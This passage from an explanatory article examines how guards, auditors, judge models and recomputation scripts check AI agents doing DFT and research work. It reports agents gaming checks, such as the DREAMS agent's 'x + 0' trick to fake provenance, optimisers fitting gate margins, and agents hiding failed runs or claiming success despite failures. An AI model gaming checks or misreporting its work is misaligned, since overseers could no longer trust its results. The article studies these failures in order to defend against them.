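DREAMS's task was to reproduce a human expert's calculation, and its results agreed closely. With PBE, a common functional, DREAMS found the hollow site more stable than the top site by 0.1078 eV (about 2.5 kcal/mol), and the expert found 0.108 eV. With LDA, a simpler functional, DREAMS found 0.318 eV and the expert 0.320 eV.

In experiments, however, CO prefers the top site. Grinberg, Yourdshahyan and Rappe (*CO on Pt(111) puzzle; A possible solution*) attributed this disagreement to the family of functionals that includes PBE, which treats different kinds of chemical bond with different accuracy. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (*Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, 2026) have since built a functional that predicts the top site and gives an adsorption energy of −1.23 eV, within the measured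 range of −1.28 to −1.20 eV.

DREAMS reports all of this and concludes that functionals of PBE's type are unlikely to match the experiments fully. But the guard had passed every setting. It can establish that the cutoff came from a suitable test, but not that PBE describes CO on platinum correctly.

An uncertainty estimate didn't help either. The developers had DREAMS repeat the comparison with an ensemble of 2,000 related functionals. On average, the ensemble favored the hollow by 0.12 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, so a tie was more than ten standard deviations away. But functionals from one family can share an error that the spread among them doesn't measure, so this is weaker evidence for the hollow than the small standard deviation suggests.

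The write-up also seems to contain a sign error. It defines the difference as top minus hollow for both PBE and the ensemble, so a positive number means the hollow is more stable. It concludes that the hollow is more stable in both cases, but only the PBE value is positive; the ensemble average is negative. The conclusion is probably right, because Abdallah and colleagues also found that the functional behind the ensemble favours the hollow. Still, the sign shows that errors can enter after the agents' report has passed, when people write the paper.

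### A good number from failed steps

The developers ran the same task without the guard to find out what it adds. They also tested two agent systems from other groups, MDCrow and ChemGraph, which they adapted for DFT. They scored each run on a fixed list of 26 essential steps, such as building the slab, testing the cutoff and computing the final difference. A step counted as executed if the agent carried it out, and as successful only if the result was valid.

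| System | Steps executed | Steps successful | Error against the expert's result | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDCrow | 39% | 23% | No final result | Not given |
| ChemGraph | 73% | 46% | 389% | 3.0 million |
| DREAMS without the guard | 100% | 81% | 0.2% | 1.8 million |
| DREAMS with the guard | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 23.9 million |

Tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes, are the usual measure of a run's cost. The figures are averages over a few runs, at least three per system. All four systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their agents, and newer models might well fail fewer steps.

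Without the guard, DREAMS got within 0.2% of the expert's answer although about a fifth of the steps had failed. In one run with LDA, three of the four slab tests failed to converge. The agent called the one combination that did converge, six layers with 8 Å of vacuum, reasonable and continued. In a run with PBE, the agent compared the total energies of slabs with different numbers of atoms, which can't show convergence because every added atom changes the total. It then chose six layers as a compromise between four and eight, without testing six.

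Anyone who checked only the final number against the expert's would have passed these runs. The developers attribute the agreement to error cancellation, which is common in DFT.

If two energies have errors e₁ and e₂, the error in their difference is e₁ − e₂. Most of the error cancels when e₁ and e₂ have the same sign and nearly the same size. Errors from a low cutoff do have the same sign, because a limited set of waves always gives an energy that is too high within the chosen model. Cancès and Dusson (2017), in *Discretization error cancellation in electronic structure calculation*, measured how much of this error cancels by computing energies at a range of cutoffs and comparing them with a reference calculation at a very high one.

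They expressed the result as a ratio:

Q = |e₁ − e₂| / (e₁ + e₂)

Q is 1 when none of the error cancels and 0 when all of it does. The table gives three of their comparisons at a cutoff of 60 Ry, converted to kcal/mol. A bohr is about half an ångström.

| Energies compared | Sum of the two errors | Error in the difference | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen molecule with bond lengths of 1.284 and 1.344 bohr | 5.9 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
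| Hydrogen molecule with bond lengths of 1.284 and 1.764 bohr | 5.4 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Two water molecules, and the hydrogen and oxygen that form them | 880 | 3.6 | 0.004 |

For hydrogen, the errors cancelled better when the two bond lengths were closer. The water example had the lowest Q, but the sum of its errors was so large that the difference was still off by 3.6 kcal/mol, while chemists usually aim for an error of about 1. Strong cancellation therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate difference. Cancès and Dusson also found that Q barely changes with the cutoff, so a higher cutoff shrinks the errors in the energies and in their difference at about the same rate.

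Errors cancel in an energy difference only if both calculations use the same settings. In the first hydrogen comparison, the separate energies were too high by about 3.01 and 2.89 kcal/mol, so the difference was off by only 0.12. If an agent recalculates the second energy at 200 Ry because a higher cutoff is more accurate, that energy's error falls to about 0.03, but the error in the difference grows to nearly 3.0 kcal/mol. Settings therefore need to be assessed together as well as separately, since both cutoffs could pass on their own.

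The comparison of CO sites has some extra protection. Writing out the two adsorption energies and subtracting them gives:

E(adsorption, top) − E(adsorption, hollow) = E(slab with CO on top) − E(slab with CO in hollow)

The energies of the clean slab and the free CO molecule cancel in the site difference, provided that both adsorption energies use the same values for them, so even a large error in the clean slab's energy would not change the result. Errors in the two remaining energies tend to be similar because the systems contain the same atoms. *Correlation-consistent Gaussian basis sets for copper solids from material-constrained atomic optimization* (2026) likewise reports that, for CO on copper, errors common to the two sites cancel in the site preference. Some of ChemGraph's runs used inconsistent reference energies, which prevents this cancellation, and its average error was 389%.

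Cancellation may not be the whole explanation for DREAMS, because some of the untested settings were probably adequate. In the PBE run without the guard, the agent picked 10 Å of vacuum on thin evidence, and the proper test in the guarded run also selected 10 Å. The developers rightly count that step as a failure, since the agent had no good grounds for its choice. They don't report how much lucky guesses and cancelling errors each contributed.

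The close agreement also warrants some caution, because a 0.2% error in this result is about 0.0002 eV, while results from separate runs varied by about 0.001 eV. The rise in successful steps from 81% to 100% is evidence that the guard helped, but the drop in error from 0.2% to 0.1% does not show that it made the answer more accurate.

Errors can also compensate within a single method. Abdallah and colleagues describe a functional, vdW-DF2, that correctly puts CO on top of a platinum atom but makes the platinum crystal 5.8% too wide. When they calculated the energies at the measured atomic spacing, vdW-DF2 gave the hollow site a lower energy by 0.073 eV, so its correct prediction of the site depended on its error in the crystal's width.

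For CO on platinum, the developers could discover all this because they already had an expert's result and a list of the right steps. With a new material, they would have no number to compare against, and the run with failed tests would have produced a report worded just as confidently.

### What the guard costs

On CO and platinum, the guarded runs used about 13 times as many tokens as the unguarded ones. The judge models account for only part of this increase. In one representative run, they made 1,444 calls, which accounted for about a third of the text that the models read and about four fifths of what they wrote.

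Most of the remaining increase came from the agents. They read about 14.6 million tokens in the representative guarded run, compared with 1.7 million in the unguarded run. They made more calls and had to look up references, write reasons and repeat rejected work. A cheaper judge model would reduce the bill, but the agents would still have used more than eight times as many input tokens as in the unguarded run.

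The guard helped very little on an easy task, calculating the spacing of atoms in solid lithium. All four systems completed every step and got the same answer, but DREAMS used an average of 4.2 million tokens with the guard and 0.47 million without it.

The developers suggest leaving the guard off for quick exploration, if somebody will check the result independently, and turning it on for results that support a final claim, which seems reasonable. They can also disable the tool-call judges and the report judge separately, but they tested only the full guard and no guard, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain with, for example, just the deterministic checks and the report judge. The report judge caught the untested vacuum spacing in the CO run, so this smaller set of checks would presumably have caught it too, but only after the production calculations had run.

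### How far to trust a flag

The developers tested the judge on 145 tool calls based on entries from real runs. They left 62 valid and put one defect into each of the other 83. A defect might be a source of the wrong kind, an implausible value, or a clean slab where the calculation needed a slab with CO. Each verdict was the majority of three attempts, and a warning counted as a flag.

Claude Opus 4.8, the judge model that DREAMS uses, caught 78 of the 83 faulty calls (94%) and wrongly flagged two of the 62 valid ones (3.2%). Those are good results, but more than half of the test cases were faulty. Faults should be much rarer in a real run, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

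Suppose that 2% of real calls are faulty. The developers don't report the true rate, so this is only an illustration. Out of 1,000 calls, 20 are faulty and 980 are valid. The judge catches about 19 of the faulty calls, and it also flags 3.2% of the valid ones, which is about 32. That makes roughly 50 flags, of which about 37% are genuine. The general formula is:

Share of flags that are genuine = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

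Here p is the share of calls that are faulty, s is the share of faulty calls the judge catches, and f is the share of valid calls it flags.

So most flags from this judge would be false alarms. A pass would be much more informative. The judge would miss about one faulty call among the 1,000, so only about 0.1% of the calls it passed would be faulty, down from 2% before the check.

The ratio of s to f determines how rare faults can become before most flags are false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, shows that if 1% of cases are positive, a test must be 99 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one for half its flags to be right. For Opus 4.8 the ratio is about 29, so at least half its flags would be right only if about 3.3% or more of calls were faulty.

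The choice of judge model makes a large difference. The table uses counts from the University of Michigan page and the developers' paper for four of the five models the developers tested, all made by Anthropic. The last column again assumes that 2% of calls are faulty.

| Judge model | Faulty calls missed, of 83 | Valid calls flagged, of 62 | Share of flags that would be genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
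| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 1 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 10 | 11% |

Sonnet 4.6 missed the fewest faults, but nearly nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on who handles the flags. In DREAMS an agent does, so false alarms mostly waste tokens and repeat calculations. A chemist who had to read every flag would soon be tempted to skip them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem in an educational product with 21 judge models. As real failures became rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate could overwhelm the people reviewing the flags. The company behind the product made its judges less sensitive but kept a set of severe failures that they always had to catch.

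Agents may develop a similar problem. If most warnings are false, a planning agent that habitually dismisses them will usually be right, as the DREAMS planner probably was about the fixed layers, but it could also dismiss a real one.

With the numbers above, the share of flagged calls also overstates the share of faulty calls, since the judge flags 5% of calls and only 2% are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for a judge's known error rates. Here, that means subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by s − f, which gives (5.0% − 3.2%) / (94.0% − 3.2%), or about 2%.

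These percentages are rough because two false alarms in 62 cases is a small count. A 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.4% to 11%. Across that range, the share of flags that are genuine would fall from about 83% to about 15%. A team can estimate its own figure by having a human review a sample of flags from real runs.

The test probably also overstates how well the judge performs. The developers wrote both the rules and the test cases, and they adjusted the rules until the judge did well on those cases. They accepted a change only if it didn't worsen the results on other cases, but the rules were still fitted to the test. When the judge disagreed with the expected verdict, they read the case to find the mistake, and it was often in the case itself. Correcting faulty cases is reasonable, but new cases from another group would be a fairer test.

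Early versions of the judge saw only a tool's name and a description of the result, and they raised false alarms about normal uses of the tool. The developers fixed this by giving the judge the tool's documentation. The judge also rejected valid calls because the explanations in the first test cases were much less detailed than those real agents write, so the developers rebuilt the test set from real runs.

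Most of the cases still come from CO on platinum, with a second chemical system added so that the rules wouldn't fit only one. Moving the guard to another kind of calculation would require new rules and a new list of sensitive settings. Humans have to supply that list because the guard doesn't identify those settings itself. Even for CO on platinum, DREAMS used a convergence threshold ten times looser than the expert's and twice the expert's smearing of electron energies, a common technique for helping metals converge. The developers think these choices may explain why its ensemble result differed from the expert's by about 0.01 eV.

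## Checking each round before the next one builds on it

Some errors show up only when several results are compared. In the docking job, the agent reran B and C with a longer search but never reran A. The report's claim that "compound C had the best docking score" therefore rests on comparing C's −8.57 from the longer search with A's −7.21 from the shorter one. The ranking is probably right, because the longer search improved C by only 0.63 kcal/mol and B by 0.26, and A would need 1.36 to catch up with C. But the report doesn't indicate the mismatch, and neither checking each call separately nor comparing the numbers with their source files would reveal it. *MolClaw* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that checked all 19 values from a five-round campaign against their source files, and the docking report would pass the same check.

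A round check happens after a round's calculations finish and before the agent uses the results to plan more calculations. It should establish whether the compared runs used the same settings, whether an apparent trend still holds when tested against a control, whether any result depends on an outdated value, and whether any planned result is missing.

### An auditor for a long campaign

In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a materials study from a research question to a manuscript, with a separate agent auditing the work along the way. They tried it on one study of copper–zinc alloys used to make methanol. The question was whether molecules that stick to the surface during the reaction draw zinc atoms up to it or push them down into the metal. The study took about two weeks, 13,679 tool calls and roughly 970 GPU-hours of DFT.

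A cheap model screens every step and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model for a full audit. Some events also call the auditor: a finished milestone, a proposed change of goal, repeated failures, contradictory evidence, a new scientific claim, heavy spending on computation, or an attempt to end the study. A human can call it too. The auditor returns one of seven verdicts:

- **Continue:** it found no serious problem.
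- **Validate:** the agent must run a missing convergence test or control.
- **Replan:** the goal stands but the plan must change.
- **Reframe:** the agent must reconsider the goal.
- **Reject:** the agent must remove or weaken an unsupported claim.
- **Recover:** the agent must return to an earlier, sound state.
- **Escalate:** a human must decide.

In one audit, the agent wanted to rank four copper surfaces by how strongly zinc prefers to sit at each, but it had sampled them with different k-point meshes, which could have produced the ranking. DREAMS reminds its agent to match settings before subtracting two energies, but this comparison involved many finished jobs. The auditor blocked the claim and required a uniform density, with the number of k-points along a side times its length in Å equal to about 50, so a 10 Å side gets five points. The agent reran the calculations and got the same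 ranking.

The team then turned the rule into a script that runs over the whole campaign. In an audit of 42 points, the script confirmed that the k-point density was uniform and flagged every energy that wasn't sufficiently converged. It exits with an error when it finds a problem, so the agent can't overlook the result as it might a warning in a log.

Default settings can cause the same trouble even when the agent makes no mistake. A formation energy compares a compound with its separate elements, and software often picks a cutoff for each material according to the elements in it. *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (2026) reports that the elemental energies in a large database often had different cutoffs from the compounds. The researchers recalculated the elemental energies with matching cutoffs, but agreement with experiment didn't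 improve. Matching the settings makes a comparison fair but doesn't make the underlying method more accurate.

Pipelines also need a rule for runs that don't converge. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code decides whether a run has converged before the agent has any input, and rejects proposals that would make the calculation use less compute. If a run fails, the system marks the result inconclusive and withholds the comparison. MatHarness applied a looser standard. Only 21 of its 50 production relaxations (runs that let the atoms settle into place) met the strict limit on forces. The other 29 reached a stable energy within a capped number of steps, and a human approved keeping them. Fei and colleagues therefore describe their main trends as qualitative to semi-quantitative.

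### Recalculating with a second potential

The auditor also recalculates key results with different software. It often uses machine-learned interatomic potentials, models trained on DFT results to predict energies much faster than DFT can. It used two of these, CHGNet and MACE, to check whether the sign of the study's main trend depended on the model.

Fei and colleagues argue that agreement between independent engines is evidence that a result is physically real. In this study it was probably weak evidence. The potentials they tested against DFT had average errors of about 0.2 eV, as large as many of the shifts the study was measuring, and MACE got the sign wrong on one of four zinc surfaces. Earlier, the agent had screened 171 configurations with another potential and concluded that most molecules hardly affect the zinc. DFT then showed that the molecules pushed zinc below the surface in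 14 of 17 cases. DFT is therefore worth running even when two potentials agree, not only when they disagree.

### The formate result

The best example of a round check in the study concerns formate, one of the molecules that form on the way to methanol. The agent calculated zinc's segregation energy, which is the energy with a zinc atom at the surface minus the energy with it deeper in the metal. It then worked out how much formate changes that number:

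Shift = segregation energy with formate − segregation energy without it

A negative shift means formate draws zinc to the surface. The agent found a shift of −0.43 eV on a flat copper surface, Cu(100), and +0.14 eV on a stepped one, Cu(211). The draft paper's central claim was that the shape of the surface reverses formate's effect.

The auditor noticed that the two calculations also differed in coverage, the fraction of surface sites that formate occupies. Coverage was 0.19 on the flat surface and 0.08 on the stepped one, so either the surface shape or the coverage could explain the change of sign. The auditor asked for a series at matched coverages. After a human approved moving computing time from a less important calculation, the agent made the new cases by removing formate molecules from the relaxed structures.

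| Surface | Coverage | Shift (eV) | In the draft claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cu(100), flat | 0.06 | −0.65 | No |
| Cu(100), flat | 0.13 | −0.11 | No |
| Cu(100), flat | 0.19 | −0.43 | Yes |
| Cu(211), stepped | 0.04 | −0.12 | No |
| Cu(211), stepped | 0.08 | +0.14 | Yes |

At low coverage, formate draws zinc up on both surfaces. The agent withdrew its claim and concluded instead that the surface's shape determines the coverage at which the effect reverses.

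The auditor was right to stop the first claim, but the second is also rather strong for five numbers. The reversal is based on two points on one surface. The flat surface showed no reversal, and its three shifts follow no clear trend. One of them, −0.65 eV, exceeds the 0.5 eV limit at which the study's own rule requires inspecting the structure, because a shift that large may mean the surface has rearranged.

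The manuscript also includes only part of the correction. It leaves out the −0.12 eV point, which overturned the original claim. It calls the sign on the flat surface "coverage-dependent", although all three shifts there are negative. It also says that separating the two effects would require matched low coverages, although the auditor ran the series for that purpose. The slip is easy to find here because Fei and colleagues published the manuscript unedited to show what the system produces, but it wouldn't be in an ordinary paper. After an audit overturns a claim, somebody should check every passage that mentions it.

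### Missing runs and stale values

The −0.12 eV point was omitted, and a check can detect an omission only by comparing the results with what was expected. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose listing the expected runs before the work starts. If the plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, so an agent can't drop a failed attempt from the record once a retry succeeds.

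MatHarness's main count would pass such a check because a reader can see where its denominator came from. The study had 25 points, set aside eight with shifts above 0.5 eV as probable rearrangements, and reported that 14 of the other 17 pushed zinc down.

Waks and Glocker also planted eight faults in small study packages and showed the packages to 18 judge models. Nearly all the judges flagged visible contradictions, such as unequal computing budgets for two methods, but only one flagged that a required results file was missing. The judges hadn't been told that the file was required, and they could abstain, so this result isn't evidence that they review badly. A human reviewer without that information would have had the same difficulty.

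Agents sometimes leave out inconvenient runs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study where agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found the opposite in its two case studies, where agents started with marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. A list of expected runs takes little effort, so it's worth having whichever behaviour is more common.

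The check should also include reading the raw output. In the four research attempts described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), agents reported success despite clear failures, partly because they judged the results from summary files they had written earlier.

The parent links in the provenance record are needed to find the results that used a stale value. When the longer search changed B's score from −8.12 to −8.38, every result that used −8.12 had to be rechecked. When an assumption shared by several parts of a study changes, the agents in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) likewise reopen the parts that used it, keep the results that are still correct and redo the rest.

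Most results usually remain valid after a rule change. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, examined 312 research records after a change to the software that extracted values from them. Treating the old versions as current would have made at least one field wrong in 11 records. Rerunning all 312 calculations would have been wasteful, but someone still had to identify the 11 affected records.

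The method fails if the record lacks a link. *Eureka* (2026) gives a short proof: a search that follows only recorded links may never reach a conclusion whose link nobody recorded, and the conclusion then stays active after its premise has failed. It is sensible to record a link when in doubt, because an unnecessary link only adds some computation.

### When the agent optimises against the checks

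An agent that faces the same checks in every round may eventually produce work that fits the checks better than it fits the task. In a crude case during the development of DREAMS, an agent passed an unsupported value through the calculator as x + 0, which gave the value a valid provenance record.

*Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (Woo, 2026) provides better evidence. Woo had agents improve parts of ASE, a widely used library for atomistic simulation. In each iteration, an agent changed the code and kept the change only if it improved a score and passed every gate (a test the agent wasn't allowed to alter).

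Some agents had to speed up six kernels, which are basic routines such as finding each atom's neighbours, without changing their results. The gates compared the new outputs with the original ones to about ten decimal places and ran some of ASE's own tests. A reviewer agent then looked for an input that made the new code go wrong, and had to run the code on that input to prove the error. These checks rejected at least 53 faulty candidates that had improved the score. The reviewer caught 51 of them after they had passed the fixed tests. One was 7.75 times faster than the original but gave different answers for some unusual crystal cells.

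Other agents designed optimisers, which search for a stable structure or for the path that atoms take during a reaction. Each optimiser's score was the number of force calculations it needed, because these take up most of the computing time. The gates rejected at least 42 candidate optimisers. An optimiser for reaction paths works on a chain of snapshots between the starting and final structures. One rejected candidate halved the number of force calculations, but 97.6% of the change from start to finish fell between two neighbouring snapshots, so it had hardly resolved the path.

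Woo also kept a held-out set of problems that the agents never saw. The path optimisers had up to 500 iterations on the same 20 reactions. After each run, Woo used the same path checks to test the final optimiser on 19 new reactions. Five of the 30 final optimisers reported at least one path as finished that the checks rejected, although all five had passed every gate in the loop.

Two of the failures show how this can happen. The agents were supposed to bring the forces below 0.05 eV/Å, but the gate accepted up to 0.15 because each optimiser measures the forces slightly differently. Stopping early saves force calculations, so an optimiser scored better if it used this margin without crossing the limit. Two final optimisers had loosened their stopping rule only for the highest-energy snapshot. They passed on the 20 familiar reactions, but on new ones the force on that snapshot was 3.3 to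 3.9 times the target, over the gate's limit of three. One of the two averaged 438 force calculations per reaction, which would have been among the best results in the study, but the penalty for its failures raised its average to 1,109.

This can happen without any agent intending it. The loop tries hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that score well and pass, which favours changes that happen to fit the gate's margins on those particular reactions. Waks and Glocker expect the same of their own method and warn that any such signal "becomes a new optimization target". The other three optimisers failed because one stretch of a path carried 64% to 67% of the change, above the limit of half. That may only be poor performance on unfamiliar reactions, but the gates in the loop had not revealed it.

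A held-out set has limits too. Woo's problems for structure optimisers all started near a stable structure. On the molecules among them, the best optimisers needed about 14 to 17 force calculations, compared with 27 for Sella, an established program. But on another group's drug-like molecules, which started far from stable shapes, the same optimisers usually needed more than twice as many as Sella and often failed to converge. The set could also have been more secure. Its files were on a shared disk that the agents' account could read, and only instructions and later audits kept the agents away. Woo found no sign in the audited transcripts that any agent had looked.

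### Fixing a claim's wording

Agents can also change claims to fit the results. Replacing the formate claim was reasonable because the record shows why it changed. But if an agent rewrites a claim after seeing the data without recording the change, a reader may mistake the new claim for a prediction that came true.

In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a claim ledger. The ledger records each claim's wording, the metric that will test it, the data it covers, and which part of the data the agent may use to choose between versions. A claim starts as "proposed" and becomes "supported" only after passing seven checks run by ordinary code. One check rejects any wording change made after the latest evidence. Others confirm that the logs exist and haven't changed, that every planned baseline has evidence, and that the agent didn't use test data to select its result.

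The developers acknowledge that the ledger records the order of its entries but not when the run took place, so an agent could see the results first and then register a claim that fits them. Ruling this out requires an outside record, such as a copy saved before the run in a repository that the agent can't rewrite. In their own case study, the developers registered four hypotheses before training but rebuilt the ledger afterwards for technical reasons, so the new ledger alone can't prove that the hypotheses came first.

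Three of the seven checks also rely on what the agent declares, including the one on test data. An agent that used the test data to choose its best result but declared otherwise would pass that check. Anyone can waive a failed check by recording a reason under the user's name, and the software doesn't verify who recorded it. Waks and Glocker's design is stricter and requires a human to approve such exceptions through an authenticated channel outside the chat.

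It's also unknown how many bad claims the ledger stops. VeriLoop's main benchmark removed the ledgers from its test cases, so the published detection rates describe other parts of the system.

### Setting up a round check

The deterministic checks can run after every round, because comparing settings, counting expected runs and looking for changed parents takes almost no computing. A judge model is better suited to particular events, and should always run on a new claim, a reversed sign or ranking, a large request for computing time, or an attempt to finish. In MatHarness, the most expensive single audit call cost about $0.006, so a team running DFT can afford to call the judge often.

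Some failures should block only the results that depend on them. If two runs have different settings, or one hasn't converged, the agent should be barred from comparing them until it reruns them. A missing control should block the claim that needs it while unrelated calculations continue. The whole campaign should stop for human review if the agent proposes to change the goal or remove a run from the expected list, since either could hide an unwelcome result.

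At least one test should stay outside the loop. For the docking job, the chemist could set aside a few molecules with measured binding to the enzyme and store the measurements where the agent's account can't read them. She would finalize the docking settings, then score these molecules once. If the agent does badly and she lets it adjust the settings in response, those molecules become part of the loop, and she will need new ones for the next test.

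## Checking the report's numbers against the data

When the agent writes its report after the last round, it can still get a number wrong while moving it from a file into a sentence. Software can check the written number in three ways. Value lookup searches the stored results for a match, as Zhou's pipeline does. Recomputation calculates the number again from the raw data, as IRIS does. An audit agent is a second agent that reads the draft, opens the files and independently works out what each number should be.

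Lookup, recomputation and audit agents can all check a finished draft. The first two are usually quick enough to run every time the writing agent changes a sentence, but an audit agent costs too much to run that often and normally runs only at the end. Recomputation software also needs to be told which calculation to repeat, because a sentence rarely contains enough detail to infer it.

### Lookup and audit agents in use

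*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system of agents that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Its software stores every value the experiments produce in a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. When the draft is ready, a script looks up each number among the values for the same experimental condition. If a number in the abstract or the results has no match, the script rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

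This kind of lookup is good at catching unsourced numbers. In a trial on ten topics, switching the registry off raised the number of papers that met the quality threshold from three to five. But Liu and colleagues inspected those five by hand and found that three contained values that no measurement had produced. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simpler version of the lookup, which blanks out any numerical table entry that isn't within 1% of a stored number.

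A check that searches the files for each reported number can reject a correct number that isn't there. VeriLoop, the system with the claim ledger, also has a script that searches the logs for each reported decimal and another that scans the code for suspicious patterns. Yang and colleagues tested the two scripts on 16 small research folders, seven of which contained a defect. The scripts blocked five of the seven, and also two of the nine sound folders. In one of these sound folders, the agent had correctly calculated a confidence interval from logged counts. In the other, it had written that a result was 1.4598 points "below" another, where the log had −1.4598.

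One of the five catches was also an accident. The report gave a total of 720.591 instead of 720.587, but the script would have blocked it even if the total had been right, because the agent had converted 28 other numbers to different units. The best audit agent judged all 16 folders correctly. The test was small, and the developers labelled the folders themselves, but it seems sensible to follow their advice and pass the lookup's flags to an audit agent instead of letting them block the report.

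Audit agents can run a paper's code as well as read it. The one in *FabScore*, a 2026 workshop paper, extracts each numerical result from a finished paper, examines the code and runs it where necessary. Human evaluators confirmed 98.6% of the fabrications it reported, though that figure doesn't show how many it missed. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe an auditor that compares the paper with the code and then repeats the experiments. Of the 188 repositories (folders of code and data) they considered, 92 had too little evidence to audit, in most cases because a dataset or a trained model was no longer available. An audit is therefore best done while the files are still where the agent left them. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* page advertises a commercial audit agent, which runs in the background and flags numbers it can't trace.

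### A recipe behind each number

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) is an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that makes it possible to recompute the numbers in a report. Whenever the agent adds or changes a number, it puts an invisible tag beside the number and writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. Each recipe includes a one-line description of what it computes.

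For the energy needed to bend compound C, a recipe in PaperAnchor's format might look like this:

```
@source("bend_C", means="DFT energy of C, docked minus relaxed, kcal/mol")
def bend_C():
    docked = load("dft/C_docked.json")["energy_eV"]
    relaxed = load("dft/C_relaxed.json")["energy_eV"]
    return 23.06 * (docked - relaxed)
```

The recipe subtracts one stored energy from the other and multiplies the difference by 23.06 to convert electronvolts to kcal/mol. If the energies differ by 0.1357 eV, the result is 3.129 kcal/mol, which rounds to the report's 3.1. The software can repeat this calculation quickly because it doesn't rerun the DFT, but the check assumes that the stored energies are right.

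A number passes if it agrees with its recipe to within half a unit in the last printed digit:

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here r is the recipe's value, v is the printed number and d is the number of decimals printed. For 3.1, d is 1 and the limit is 0.05. The difference is 0.029, so the number passes.

In Nguyen and Bagci's own example, an agent prints an accuracy of 84.8%, but the recipe returns 81.8421. The limit is again 0.05, and the difference is 2.9579, so the number fails. The correct figure, 81.8, differs from the recipe's value by only 0.0421 and would pass. Basing the limit on the printed precision is stricter than allowing a fixed percentage, so it also catches small errors. In one real draft, an agent printed 15.1 where the data gave 15.04, a difference of 0.06, which exceeds the limit.

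An agent could satisfy this rule dishonestly, or just lazily, with a recipe that returns whatever the report says. PaperAnchor therefore restricts what a recipe may do:

- It must read at least one file outside the paper's own folder.
- It may not read prose notes, such as Markdown files, because they go out of date.
- Every file it reads must have existed when the writing session began and must not have changed since. The software takes a snapshot of the repository at the start to check this.
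- It may not contain the printed number as a typed-in constant, and it may not round.

The snapshot stops an agent from writing a data file and then citing it. An agent that runs a new calculation while writing also can't use the output until somebody takes a new snapshot. The snapshot doesn't establish where a file came from. The data files behind the catalyst paper, which no DFT run had produced, would pass if they were already there when the session began.

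The ban on constants also has a gap. The software searches for the printed number itself, so a recipe that opened a data file but returned 80 + 4.8 without using it would apparently pass. This resembles the DREAMS agent's x + 0 trick. No agent in Nguyen and Bagci's main tests altered a recipe to fit a wrong number, but a chemist who reads the recipes should check for this.

When a number fails, the agent gets a message with the line, the printed number and the recipe's value. The message tells the agent to check first that the recipe computes what the sentence claims and, if it does, to correct the number and leave the recipe alone. A number without a tag also fails. The software skips whole numbers below 10, which are mostly counts and section numbers, so it would miss an error in a phrase like "3 of 5 molecules".

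### A test on 300 numbers

Nguyen and Bagci needed mistakes that agents had made unprompted to measure how well each kind of check works. They took ten machine-learning repositories with public raw results, removed the papers, and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise drafts over four rounds. The 40 final drafts contained 1,192 numbers that the agents had added or changed, and Nguyen and Bagci drew 300 of them at random.

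Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, each audited all 300 numbers from the raw data without seeing the recipes. Both marked 13 (about 4%) as wrong and 193 as right. They disagreed about nine, and at least one of them classed the other 85 as settings, conventions or not claims. One team member then recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand, and a second repeated 50 of those calculations. They found 16 errors, including two in numbers that both models had marked as right.

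For the recomputation test, the model that had written each draft later added tags and recipes without changing the text. The table compares the checks. "Opus audit" is an agent that gave every number a probability of being wrong. The cutoff for flagging a number was chosen afterwards so that the agent flagged no more of the 193 correct numbers than recomputation did.

| Check | Errors caught, of the 13 both models found | Correct numbers flagged, of 193 | Errors caught, of the 16 found by hand | False alarms in the hand-checked set |
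|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value lookup | 1 | 22 | 3 | 8 |
| Recomputation | 12 | 24 | 14 | 27 |
| Opus audit | 11 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Recomputation or Opus audit | 13 | 36 | 16 | 31 |

Lookup and recomputation flagged about the same number of correct values, but recomputation caught 12 times as many errors. A chemist who investigated every flag in the first two columns would find a real error in one of every 23 flags from lookup, compared with one of every three from recomputation.

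The count of 31 false alarms is inflated because the hand-checked set included every correct number that recomputation had flagged, far more than a random sample would contain. A better estimate of the false-alarm rate is 24 flagged out of 193 correct numbers, or about 12%. That is still a lot, but most of the false alarms came from faults in the recipe or the tag. Eight recipes computed the wrong quantity, seven read a Markdown note, four numbers had no tag, and three recipes produced no result. A writing agent can often fix such faults when it receives the message, so it would be a mistake to send all these flags straight to a human.

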